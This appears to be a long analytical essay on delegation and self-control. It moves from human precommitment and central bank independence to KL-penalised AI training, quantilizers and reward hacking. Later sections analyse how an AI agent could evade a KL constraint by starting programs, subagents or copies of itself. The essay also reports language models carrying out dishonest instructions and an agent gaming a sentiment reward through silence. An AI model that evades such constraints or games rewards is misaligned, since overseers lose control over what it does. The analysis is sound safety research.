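How much this matters depends on why the person needed a delegate. Suppose refusing the evening snack is worth 5, and the person would by default eat it nine times out of ten. If a friend keeps the snack and brings it over on request, and the person would by default ask for it only one evening in twenty, the value of the evening to an agent with a KL cost rises from 2.76 to 4.95, close to the maximum of 5. An obedient friend is good enough for this agent, because its values haven't changed and it doesn't want to cancel the arrangement.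 Schelling's evening self does want to cancel it, and will call the friend to ask for the snack.

Governments, like the evening self, can undo the delegation, and this was the main objection to Rogoff's proposal. Referees told him that a central bank's independence was only superficial, because the government could end it whenever it liked. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* argues more precisely that if a government can't commit itself to low inflation, it can't commit itself to leaving its contract with the central bank unchanged either, so the contract only relocates the problem.

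Rogoff argues that the government only needs to be slow to take back control, and hearings, debates and votes take time. Surprise inflation has short-lived effects, so a central bank that keeps control for a year or two removes most of the temptation, even if the legislature could eventually abolish it. Similarly, if a craving passes within an hour, it is enough to leave the tempting item with a friend who lives an hour away. Rogoff adds that somebody must gain from the delay. Creditors, for example, lose from surprise inflation and will use every available procedure to hold up a change. If everyone in the legislature agreed to overrule the central bank, nobody would try to delay the change.

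Economists have also studied delegates who are hard to replace. Driffill and Rotondi, in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, argue that if a government suffers a loss whenever it sacks a central banker, more economies can sustain zero inflation with delegation than without it. *The Time Inconsistency of Delegation-Based Time Inconsistency Solutions in Monetary Policy* presents a proof that such losses solve the problem only if the government is infinitely averse to changing the central bank's contract. Part of the disagreement seems to be about whether delegation must work in every case to count as a solution, or only in some.

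A lawsuit in the United States is testing how well the law protects central bankers from dismissal. By law, a president can remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, only for cause. President Trump, who wants lower interest rates, has been trying to remove Lisa Cook since August 2025. His stated reason is an allegation of mortgage fraud, which Cook denies and calls a pretext. Sherman (2026) reports in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* that the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that presidents may fire the heads of other independent agencies at will, but voted five to four to let Cook stay while her lawsuit continues. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that removing her without notice or review would make the protection "little more than at-will employment". He added that Trump could try again after giving her notice and a chance to respond.

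The administration then set up a committee of inquiry. In mid-November Cook refused to appear before it, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Fifteen months after the first attempt to remove her, she was still in office, though she may still be removed. Rogoff had this kind of delay in mind, and it depends on someone with a strong interest in using the procedures.

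The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September 2026, under a chairman Trump had appointed that year. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* that Trump and some of his advisers blamed the wider rate-setting committee, which has 12 voting members. Replacing one delegate changes little if the authority belongs to a group whose members leave at different times. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the new chairman acted against the wishes of the president who chose him.

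Delegation also requires a principal who wants a suitable delegate. Rogoff's argument concerns what would be good for society, but Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) point out that the government makes the appointment, and they study a government that cares about being re-elected instead. A person choosing a friend to hold the chocolate could likewise pick one who will give in easily.

### Do people try less when someone helps?

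A helpful delegate might also weaken the principal's own effort, an effect Gráinne Fitzsimons and Eli Finkel called self-regulatory outsourcing. In the first of three experiments in *Outsourcing Self-Regulation* (2011), people who thought about how their romantic partner helped with their health goals planned to spend less time and effort on their health in the following week than people who thought about their partner's help with career goals. The difference was larger among people who had just done a mentally tiring task. In the second, people who thought about how their partner helped them do well academically put off an academic task for longer than two comparison groups did, and left themselves less time for it.

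Later attempts to repeat the first experiment found the opposite. In *For Better or for Worse*, Briskin, Kopetz and colleagues, including Fitzsimons herself, analysed data from 850 people in three studies. The first study followed the original procedure with 210 women. Each woman described one way her partner helped with either her health or her career, then rated how much effort she planned to put into her health, from 1 (much less than usual) to 5 (much more). The average was 3.37 for women who described help with health and 2.94 for those who described help with a career. In the second study, with 337 women, the averages were 3.35 and 3.08.

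Mental tiredness had no consistent effect. In the first study, thinking about a helpful partner led women to plan more effort only if they had done the harder task, which was to retype a paragraph while leaving out vowels under an awkward rule. In the second, it led both tired and untired women to plan more effort. In both studies, women who had thought about their partner's help with health also said that their health mattered more to them, which may be why they planned to do more. A third study, with 303 men and women, found no difference in planned effort between practical help and emotional support, but it had no group without support.

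The replications are better evidence on planned effort than the original experiment, because they were larger and the researchers preregistered the first one. Their weaknesses are that all the participants came from an online labour market, and that the researchers excluded more people from the tiring-task group because more of them failed to follow the instructions. The replications also measured only what people intended to do about health and fitness, so they don't directly contradict the experiment on procrastination, which measured what people did.

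The KL model allows for both results. If someone's partner cooks healthy dinners, an evening run may add less to their health than before, so they become less likely to go, just as the agent refuses the snack less often when refusing is worth less. But the dinners might instead make a long-standing goal seem achievable, which raises the value of running. A fall in effort is also not always a loss. Someone who stops cooking because their partner does it well saves effort and still eats well, and loses out only if they count on more help than they get.

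### Machines as delegates

A human delegate may refuse an order for reasons of their own. An accountant, for example, might refuse to invent expenses, which protects the tax authority and sometimes the client. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied machine delegates by having people instruct them to carry out tasks in which cheating paid.

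In one task, the delegate reported the result of a die roll, and overstating the number earned more money. The researchers had some people instruct the machine by choosing honest or biased examples for it to learn from, and others by setting a broad goal that prioritized either honesty or profit (Scientific American, *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*, 2025). Both methods let people get a dishonest report without explicitly instructing the machine to lie, and requests for cheating increased. The pattern was the same whether people chose to delegate or had to.

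The researchers also let people write instructions in ordinary language for either other people or large language models. One participant told the machine to do what it thought right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". People did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. The delegates' behavior differed more, with language models far more likely than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. An explicit prohibition on cheating in that particular task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. These results apply to models available by 2025, and later models may refuse more often.

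The increase in requests for cheating fits the idea that delegation saves the principal from overriding a default. Suppose someone would by default misreport a die roll one time in fifty. Guaranteeing a false report would then have a control cost of 3.91. If the same person would by default set a machine's goal to profit half the time, the control cost of getting the same false report falls to 0.69. Here delegation gets around a habit of honesty, so the saving is bad for everyone else. But people might also ask for more cheating because a vague instruction makes them feel less responsible. That would change how much they mind the result, not their default, and the experiments don't distinguish the two.

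The human delegates' refusals also matter for revocability. A delegate with their own standards gives the principal some protection against bad orders, including ones the principal would later regret. A machine that carries out every order offers no such protection, like the friend who hands over the chocolate on request. It can still save effort for someone whose wishes are stable.

Someone who asks an AI assistant to draft every letter saves effort each time, but may also change their own default. Suppose a person would at first start half of their letters unaided by default, and that this default shifts with each letter at the rate in Piray and Daw's simulations. After handing 100 letters in a row to the assistant, they would start only 18 per cent unaided by default, and the control cost of making sure they started a letter unaided would have risen from 0.69 to 1.70. If they had written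 one letter in five themselves, that cost would have risen only to 1.17.

This calculation covers the habit of working alone but not the skill. In the KL model, a loss of skill would lower the value of the unaided letter and make the assistant even more attractive. Whether that matters depends on how often the person will have to write without an assistant. People may also misjudge when they need help. Gilbert's participants chose reminders more often than their memory justified, and someone who underrates their own writing could similarly use an assistant more often than they need to.

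## What a KL penalty charges an AI agent for, and when

Resisting a snack takes effort when it is within reach, and a person can avoid that effort by keeping snacks out of the house. Whether an AI agent could gain anything in a similar way depends on what its KL penalty measures and when the penalty applies. For most language models, it applies only during training.

### From a base model to a penalized reward

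A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers fine-tune such a model, or train it further, using rewards. They usually start with a model that already follows instructions and keep a frozen copy of it as the base policy. The model in training writes a reply to a prompt, and a reward model, a separate network that predicts how people would rate the reply, scores it. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer instead. The developers then compute the probability that the model in training and the base policy each give to every token in the reply.

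For each token in a reply, the training algorithm takes the logarithm of the new model's probability divided by the base model's. Suppose the reply opens with "Certainly", which the new model does 40 per cent of the time and the base model 10 per cent. That token contributes ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39. If the new model gives the next token a probability of 0.6 and the base model gives it 0.9, that token contributes −0.41. If the two models give each remaining token the same probability, the reply's total is 0.98. The algorithm subtracts λ times this total from the reward, then adjusts the model so that replies with a high net score become more likely.

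The KL divergence is the average of this total over the replies that the new model writes. "Lifetime KL" here means the expected sum of an agent's step-by-step divergences over a whole run, which may last thousands of steps. The best policy has the same form as in the crisps example, with whole replies in place of single actions.

### Weights, caps and budgets

A weighted penalty lets the agent depart from the base policy as far as the reward justifies. Suppose λ is 1 and the base policy produces some outcome one time in a million. If the reward for that outcome is 10 higher than for any other, the best policy produces it about 2 per cent of the time. If the reward is 20 higher, the best policy produces it 99.8 per cent of the time. So a weighted penalty gives no guarantee unless we know how large the rewards can be.

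A fixed cap limits the divergence, whatever the reward. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes a compromise in which developers choose a target divergence and a controller adjusts the penalty's weight. The controller raises the weight by up to 2 per cent per update when the divergence is above the target, and lowers it when the divergence is below. This moves the average divergence towards the target but doesn't guarantee that it stays under it. Lambert adds that developers have mostly returned to a small fixed weight, and that several recent recipes for training agents have no KL penalty.

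A third arrangement gives the agent a new KL budget for each episode (one conversation or task). Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) adopted it in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* after failing to find a workable fixed penalty weight. With a low weight, the agent eventually found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, and with a high one it never learned anything. They therefore built a network that cannot exceed a given divergence, and allowed it 10 or 20 nats per episode.

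Resetting the budget each episode weakens the protection when an agent runs many times. With 5 nats per episode, an agent can raise the chance of a one-in-a-million event to about 41 per cent each time, as the calculation below shows. Over ten episodes, the event then has a 99.5 per cent chance of happening at least once. If the 5 nats had to last for all ten episodes, that chance would be at most about 49 per cent.

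A limit per token can be looser still, since 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total instead. When they lengthened episodes without raising the total budget, their agents misbehaved at least as often per reply, even though the average divergence per token fell.

### The agent's outputs and everything else

The penalty applies only to what the agent itself writes or does. The probability of a whole run is the product of the agent's probabilities for its own outputs and the environment's probabilities for its responses. The divergence is calculated from the ratio of the run's probability under the agent to its probability under the base policy. If the environment would respond to the same outputs in the same way under both, its probabilities cancel and only those of the agent's outputs remain.

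If the base policy would type a command that starts a program one time in a thousand, an agent that always types it adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to its KL divergence from the base policy. This amount is the same whether the program adds two numbers or searches through a billion designs, because the agent doesn't write the program's output. The same is true when a web page loads, a person answers an email or another process takes over the work, as long as each responds to a given message in the same way whichever policy sent it.

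In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, an agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base model, Mixtral, played the student. The agent's reward depended on how positively a sentiment-rating program scored the student's replies, but only the teacher's tokens counted towards the KL budget.

The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the program rated an empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. An agent with a budget of 20 nats used much of it on its first few silences and very little after that. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the episode, which again used up budget mostly the first time. With 10 nats, agents fell silent less reliably. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of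 the time, and to the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent of the time.

Silence came to incur little KL penalty because the base model predicts each token from the conversation so far, and after several blank turns it assigns a high probability to another. The agent's early outputs changed the situation it faced later, and so changed the default. Leaving the snack in the shop similarly changes the situation and the default for the following thirty evenings.

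### Who weighs the cost at the moment of acting

Once training is over, developers can discard the frozen copy and the penalty. The finished model keeps the tendencies training gave it, but it is no longer penalized for departing from the base policy, so it has no reason to look for ways around the penalty while in use.

Training can still favour habits that keep the divergence low. Suppose a task needs fifty unusual answers, each adding 2 nats to the divergence, but the model could instead type one unusual command, adding 7 nats, to start a program that produces all fifty. If λ is 0.05, the penalty subtracts 5 from the reward when the model answers directly and 0.35 when it uses the command. If the results are equally good, training will favour the command, provided that the model tries it often enough for the algorithm to reinforce it. The finished model may then write programs out of habit,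 even though the penalty no longer applies.

By contrast, an agent that plans at run time with the penalty in its objective compares the available routes before it acts, as Todorov's controllers do, and can pick a low-penalty route it has never tried. This is much closer to the shopper who thinks ahead to thirty evenings in the kitchen. The teacher agent falls in between, because its network enforces the budget during every episode but it learned in training how to allocate the nats.

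People incur the control cost each time they override a habit, and many plan around it. An ordinary fine-tuned model incurs no KL penalty as it acts and has no reason to avoid one. The claim that an AI agent would build tools *in order to* escape its KL penalty could therefore be true only of an agent that plans under the penalty. For a fine-tuned model, the most one can say is that training under the penalty may have selected for building tools.

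### What a lifetime cap guarantees

Although the penalty ignores what programs and other people do, a cap on lifetime KL limits the chance of anything they might do as a result of the agent's actions. Take any event, such as the loss of a company's database. Let p be the probability that it happens at some point if the base policy acts, and x the probability if the agent acts. Some runs include the event and the rest don't. For a given x, the agent keeps its divergence lowest by multiplying the probability of every run that includes the event by the same factor, x/p, and the probability of every other run by (1 − x)/(1 − p). Any less even change adds to the divergence. So if B is the cap,

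x × ln(x/p) + (1 − x) × ln[(1 − x)/(1 − p)] ≤ B

It makes no difference whether the agent deletes the database itself, writes a script that deletes it or persuades an employee to delete it. All of these runs include the event, and p includes every way the base policy could have caused it.

With a cap of 5 nats and a base probability of one in a million, the largest x that satisfies the inequality is about 0.41. An agent reaches that ceiling only if it can steer events that precisely, but that ceiling is very high for something that would almost never happen under the base policy.

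There is a simple approximation for rare events, which never understates the ceiling:

x ≤ (B + 0.69)/ln(1/p)

The base probability p appears only inside a logarithm, so a much safer base policy helps little. If p falls from one in a million to one in a billion, the exact ceiling falls only from 41 to 27 per cent. At 13.8 nats (ln 1,000,000), the agent can make the one-in-a-million event certain.

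The guarantee also depends on which model serves as the base. Lambert notes that developers sometimes use a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. Suppose one round with a cap of 5 nats raises the event's probability to 0.41, and the developers use the resulting model as the base for the next round. Making the event certain then takes ln(1/0.41), or 0.89 nats. Both rounds respect the cap, but the final model is 13.8 nats from the original base. A base model that imitates people imperfectly may also give an event a higher probability than those people would.

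### Limiting every ratio instead of the average

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a stricter form of mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal well enough without pushing for the best possible result. A quantilizer ranks the actions a base policy might take by how useful they appear, then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. If the base policy imitates people and q is 10 per cent, the quantilizer picks from the top tenth of what people might do, whereas a maximizer would pick the single action with the highest score.

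A quantilizer is safer because it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). Its KL divergence is ln(1/q), so a quantilizer that uses the top 0.67 per cent has a divergence of 5 nats, the same as the cap above. But it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event only to 148 in a million. The table compares the two ceilings for that event at other divergences.

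| KL divergence (nats) | Ceiling under a KL cap | Ceiling for a quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |
| 13.8 | 100% | 100% |

The gap arises because KL divergence is an average of log ratios across runs. An agent at the 41 per cent ceiling has made the event about 411,000 times as likely, and the logarithm of that ratio is 12.9. In the other 59 per cent of runs, the logarithm is −0.53. The weighted average is 0.41 × 12.9 − 0.59 × 0.53, or about 5. The quantilizer keeps the ratio at or below 148 in every run, so it can't use the whole KL limit on a single outcome.

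This also limits harm that nobody thought to measure. *New paper*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, explains that a 10 per cent quantilizer causes at most ten times the expected harm of its base policy, and a 1 per cent quantilizer at most a hundred times. No other strategy gets more measured utility with the same protection. A quantilizer could still hand its task to a maximizer, but at most 1/q times as often as the base policy would.

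The same limit applies to good outcomes. If only one in a million of the base policy's attempts would solve a problem, a quantilizer that uses the top 0.67 per cent will almost always fail. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The protection also weakens if the agent quantilizes each step separately, because the probability ratios multiply across steps. Over ten steps, a 10 per cent quantilizer could make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely.

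Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a car in a valley had to reach a finishing line but was rewarded for how far right it was. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. The third was a pinball game in which players could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. People played each task many times, and the quantilizers learned to imitate only the highest-scoring fraction of those games. Agents trained simply to maximize the reward exploited its flaws. For example, the car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned until it fell over.

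The quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks, but only the 1 per cent quantilizer on the hopping task clearly beat an agent that imitated all the human games. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee requires a limit on how much better an action can be than its measured reward suggests. Only the pinball task met that condition, yet the largest gain came in the hopping task. The trained networks also only approximated true quantilizers, so these results are better evidence of how hard the method is to apply than of whether the theorem holds.

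Developers can get similar protection at run time by sampling several replies from the base model and keeping the one with the highest score. With n samples, no reply becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) shows that ln n − (n − 1)/n, which many researchers had used as the exact divergence for this method, is an upper bound. With 148 samples, the divergence is therefore at most 4.0 nats, and the developers use extra computation instead of a penalty. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true quality can still rise at first and then fall as selection gets stronger, and proposes ways of stopping earlier.

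### Huge measured rewards at a tiny divergence

Even a very small KL divergence may not keep an agent useful if the reward has large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) considered a measured reward that equals the true value of an outcome plus an error. They showed that whether a small KL divergence keeps the agent useful depends on the tail of the reward distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of a reward above t falls as t grows. A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential.

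Their construction picks a very high threshold t and raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t. Outcomes that are worth at least t then occur with probability c/t, which adds about c to the expected reward. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) × ln[(c/t)/P(reward > t)]

Suppose the reward has a heavy tail, so that the probability of a reward above t is 1/t². With c at 100 and t at one million, the agent gains at least 100 units of measured reward with a divergence of 0.0017 nats. With t at a hundred million, the same gain requires 0.00002 nats. If the tail is instead exponential, with a probability of e^(−t), the logarithm in the divergence grows about as fast as t, so the divergence stays near 100 nats however high t is.

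This is compatible with the ceiling on rare events. At a KL divergence of 0.0017 nats, an event with a base probability of one in a million can't become more likely than about 0.04 per cent. The agent behaves like the base policy in nearly every run, and its average reward is high only because a few runs have extremely high scores. "Catastrophic" here means that the measured reward can grow without limit while the true value is no higher than the base policy's. A small probability may still matter a great deal if the harm in those few runs is also extreme.

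When the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues showed that the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the weight on the KL penalty falls. They also studied an agent that picks at random among outcomes above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. Under slightly stronger conditions, heavy-tailed errors make this agent no better than the base policy as the threshold rises. So although a quantilizer limits harm, it may not be useful when the threshold is high.

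They then tested two reward models by scoring tens of thousands of sequences, some made of random tokens and some written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The base model would almost never write the best of these, so using it 1 per cent of the time would have taken about 13 nats of KL divergence, and would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02. This is evidence against the problem in those two models, but it doesn't rule out the problem in later ones, and real errors are probably not independent of quality.

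An agent under a weighted penalty also won't necessarily choose a policy with a tiny divergence just because one exists. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence would grow, which might still produce something of value. They worry more about a cap on the divergence. Once the measured reward is enormous, an agent loses almost no reward by letting the quality of its ordinary replies fall, and it gains a lot by making its rare exploits more extreme. Their informal argument considers three quantities the agent can adjust (the quality of its ordinary replies, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how extreme those exploits are), and they don't prove that training would lead to this outcome.

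Limiting the reward prevents the problem in principle. If a reply's reward lies between 0 and 1, the best policy under a weighted penalty makes no reply more than exp(1/λ) times as likely as under the reference model. At a λ of 0.2, this limit is 148, the same as for the quantilizer above. At 0.05, which Lambert gives as the weight in one current training library, the limit is about 485 million and offers hardly any protection against rare replies.

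### Tails, links and other divergences

Later work has clarified when errors in a reward do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing a measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form holds depends on the tail of the error's distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In one of its examples, large errors tend to occur where the true value is low, so optimizing the measure drives the true value to zero. A lighter tail makes the true value fall faster in that example, so knowing the tail isn't enough to predict whether optimization will do harm.

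Others have looked for a better penalty. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* shows that if the base policy's rewards have tails as light as a normal distribution's, the gain in reward is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. It also shows that Rényi divergence can give tighter limits when more is known about the tails. Rényi divergence has an adjustable order and equals KL divergence at order 1. Higher orders give more weight to the largest ratios between the new policy's probabilities and the base policy's. At infinite order, it is the logarithm of the largest ratio, which a quantilizer limits. With a cap of 5 nats, the highest possible probability of the one-in-a-million event falls from 41 per cent at order 1 to 1.2 per cent at order 2 and 0.036 per cent at order 10.

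Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that for any order above 1, a fixed cap keeps the gain in measured reward finite for many heavy-tailed rewards. Their condition covers tails that fall like exp(−√t), but not the 1/t² tail in the example above. They also trained a small language model on rewards raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which exaggerated the extremes but kept the ranking of replies the same. A stronger reward model, not used in training, scored the results. Its scores rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty as the model moved away from the base policy, whereas with orders from 2 to 10 they rose and levelled off.

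The same thing happened when the researchers trained a model to find nonsensical token sequences that fooled a reward model, which produced a heavy tail without any artificial stretching. So the light tails that Kwa and colleagues measured may not last once an agent starts searching for errors. Some of the improvement with higher-order Rényi divergences may have come from a heavier penalty, though, because Zhang and colleagues used the same weight for every order, and a Rényi divergence of higher order is never smaller than the KL divergence.

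Limiting rare outcomes does not help when the reward is wrong about common ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect of optimization in a small example where the base policy has a true reward of 0.31. With one flawed reward measure, the true reward rose to 0.67 before falling to 0.40. With another, the error favoured an output that the base policy was already fairly likely to produce, and the true reward fell from the start. Even a method that allowed only limited changes ended with a measured reward of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04.

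## The argument that tools and subagents let an agent escape

Someone who dreads tax forms can replace a week of effort with a few minutes by phoning an accountant. An AI agent under a KL penalty might similarly be able to start a program or a subagent (a separate AI process with its own task) to do the hard part of a job. If the penalty depends only on what the agent itself writes, the agent could get highly optimized results while staying close to its base policy.

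### Settling for enough

The idea is older than today's language models. It began as an objection to satisficers, agents that accept any plan they expect to be good enough. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes one that is content with an expected nine paperclips, so it can stop once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. A maximizer would go on making paperclips for as long as it could. But a satisficer that can rewrite its own code has an easy way to reach its target, which is to turn itself into a maximizer. For a goal U,

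E(U, if a maximizer of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

where E is the expected value. The maximizer always picks the action with the highest expected U, and the satisficer sometimes picks another. (Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others punish an agent for being a maximizer.) If the plan for reaching the target is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting is the easier option.

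A reader called BruceyB replied with a case in which rewriting is the only way to succeed. A satisficer with the same target enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers nine, then ten if it turns down the nine. A satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss it expects 8.5 and misses its target. A maximizer would hold out for ten, so before the toss it expects exactly nine.

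Other readers thought the post's title went too far, because a satisficer whose current plan already meets its target gains nothing by rewriting itself and is indifferent to doing so. A satisficer that chooses a whole strategy in advance can also decide to refuse the nine paperclips without changing its code, though Armstrong replies that it is then already behaving as a maximizer. Even so, a satisficer has no reason to *avoid* creating a maximizer. One commenter thought the practical danger was that a satisficer might build a maximizing machine to gather resources, then stop once it reached its target while the machine carried on.

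*Mild optimization*, a page on the forum LessWrong, raises the same worry about agents that limit their effort. The aim is an AI that paints one car pink when asked, and then stops. But a clever enough person who wants to avoid unreasonable effort may build an AI to do the work, since that takes only limited effort. The page doesn't count this kind of delegation as mild optimization, however little effort the first agent makes. KL divergence from a base policy is one measure of an agent's effort, so a KL penalty may also fail to stop an agent from delegating in this way.

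### Four premises and two prices

For an agent under a KL penalty, the argument needs four premises:

1. Only the agent's own outputs add to its KL divergence.
2. The base policy has a real chance of building or starting an optimizer.
3. Nothing holds that optimizer near the base policy.
4. Training or planning leads the agent to this route.

Suppose a job takes 500 steps, and the base policy would get each step right 90 per cent of the time. An agent that always takes the right step adds 500 × ln(1/0.9) = 52.7 nats to its lifetime KL. Now suppose a program can do the whole job, and the base policy would start it once in a thousand runs. An agent that always starts the program adds ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats.

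The difference matters a lot under either kind of limit. In the table, only complete success earns reward. In the last row, success is worth 20 units of reward and λ is 1, so the best policy multiplies the default odds of success by exp(20).

| | Taking all 500 steps | Starting the program |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence if success is certain | 52.7 nats | 6.9 nats |
| Best chance of success under a cap of 5 nats | 10% | 80% |
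| Chance of success under a weighted penalty | about 1 in 160 trillion | over 99.999% |

Under the weighted penalty, the agent almost never succeeds without the program and almost always succeeds with it, even though the reward and the penalty are the same in both cases. But the comparison favors the program, because it assumes that the program always works, that somebody else has already written it, and that the agent learns to use it.

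### Whose outputs count

The premise that only the agent's outputs count follows from how developers calculate the penalty, which leaves out the responses of programs and people. The agent usually has to do something with a response, but this can also add little to the penalty. Suppose the answer to a problem is a twelve-digit number. If the base policy can only guess, it writes the right number about once in a trillion attempts, and an agent that always writes it adds 27.6 nats. But once a program has printed the number, the base policy might copy it correctly 95 per cent of the time. The agent then adds only 0.05 nats, because the program's answer has changed what the base policy would write by default.

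One objection, made in the LessWrong essay *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, is that developers care about outcomes more than about the words an agent types. The essay suggests that training should ideally minimize the change in the probabilities of outcomes. A limit on the agent's actions already does some of this, because the KL divergence between the outcomes of two policies can never exceed the divergence between their actions. Grouping runs by outcome only discards information. The program therefore can't change the probabilities of outcomes further than the agent's own divergence allows.

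A limit of this kind does not depend on what is at stake. Raising the chance of an error from 1 to 2 per cent adds the same divergence whether the error is a misprinted label or a lost database.

### What the base policy might start

A KL penalty rules out any reply to which the base policy gives zero probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that language models seldom give any token a probability of exactly zero, so in principle the base policy could write almost any program. But the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small, and making such a sequence likely incurs a very large penalty.

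If the base policy would write each correct token of a 300-token program 80 per cent of the time, writing the program reliably adds 66.9 nats of KL divergence, compared with 52.7 for taking the 500 steps directly. If a million different programs would work equally well and were equally likely, the figure would fall by ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, to 53.1, which is still slightly more than taking the steps directly. An agent that has to write its own optimizer may therefore need to use it for several jobs before the total is lower. Over ten jobs, writing the program once and starting it each time would add at most 136 nats, against 527 for doing everything step by step.

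Starting an existing program is much more promising. People who write code run route planners, equation solvers and search programs all the time, so a base model that imitates them should do so fairly often. It should be far less likely to start a powerful general-purpose agent and give it an open-ended goal. If it had a one in ten chance of starting a route planner and a one in a billion chance of starting such an agent, making the launch certain would add 2.3 nats of KL divergence for the planner and 20.7 for the agent. The premise is therefore most likely to hold for narrow tools, which are the optimizers people worry about least.

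### How far ten bits go

The command that starts a program can be very short, and we can calculate how much a short message can achieve. A quantilizer that picks at random from the best 1/1,024 of what its base policy would do diverges from that policy by 6.9 nats, or ten bits. Suppose an optimizer is limited to ten bits of output, enough to select one of 1,024 messages, and always sends the best one. Allowing for a few extra bits, the two can do about equally well at their measured goal.

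Suppose first that the base policy types random bits, and that a computer runs the first complete program it receives and ignores the rest. Any particular ten-bit program then runs with probability 1/1,024. Since the best of these programs alone accounts for that much of the base policy's probability, everything the quantilizer might pick is at least as good.

If the optimizer has a list of plans drawn at random from the base policy, its message can be a position on that list. The first 8,192 plans have a 99.97 per cent chance of including at least one from the best 1/1,024 of the base policy's plans. A position among 8,192 takes thirteen bits, so with three more bits the optimizer almost always finds a plan that the quantilizer might have picked, and usually one of the better ones.

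This looks bad for quantilizers, since few people would feel safe with a superhuman optimizer just because its messages were short. Ten bits might be enough to start another machine. But the first half of the proof needs a base policy that gives short programs a high probability. Random typing does that, whereas a model of careful office workers might almost never type the program in question, however short it is. The equivalence also covers only scores on the measured goal. With a fixed list, the optimizer can choose the same plan every time, even if the base policy would hardly ever choose it, whereas the quantilizer can't make any plan more than 1,024 times as likely as it was under the base policy.

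### Optimizers without a base policy

A search program that ranks a billion designs and returns the best has no base policy to stay near. If the agent instead drew a billion designs from its own base policy and kept the best, its divergence could reach 19.7 nats. When it hands the search to a program, the only divergence is whatever it takes to launch the program. The search can also turn up designs that exploit errors in the score, which is one of the things KL penalties are supposed to discourage.

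Unrestrained optimization can enter in less obvious ways too. *Mild optimization* gives the example of a thermostat, which keeps one part of the world at a particular temperature. At many points in a computation, taking the highest-ranked option is also as easy as taking a random good one. An agent could therefore add a lot of optimization without building anything that looks like a subagent.

Still, an agent that wants a capable helper may find it easiest to start a copy of itself, which has had the same training. Making an equally capable system with different tendencies would probably take a new round of training, and the agent would then have to get that system to do what it wanted. This gives a cautious agent a reason to avoid unrestrained optimizers. But using copies can still loosen the constraint, because ten copies with a KL budget of 5 nats each have 50 nats between them unless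 one budget covers them all.

It would also be hard to forbid subagents. *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), another post by Armstrong, asks whether an employee, or someone the agent has seduced, counts as a subagent. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be a work of art or a slow computer. Armstrong's best attempt at a definition is that subagents plan and react to events, so they might deflect a meteor headed for Earth. But if a rule used this definition, an agent would build helpers that didn't react in the specified way. A cap on KL divergence avoids this difficulty because it applies only to what the agent itself writes, so nobody has to decide what counts as a subagent.

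### How an agent would find the route

Even if a route with a low KL penalty exists, the agent has to find it. Suppose a model has learned that carrying someone out of a burning building is good and leaving them inside is bad. The essay *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* argues that such a model generally won't blow up the building to get the person out faster, unless similar strategies have worked for it before. Reinforcement learning mostly makes actions more likely after the model has tried them and been rewarded. On this view, a fine-tuned model will rarely invent a strange way of delegating its work.

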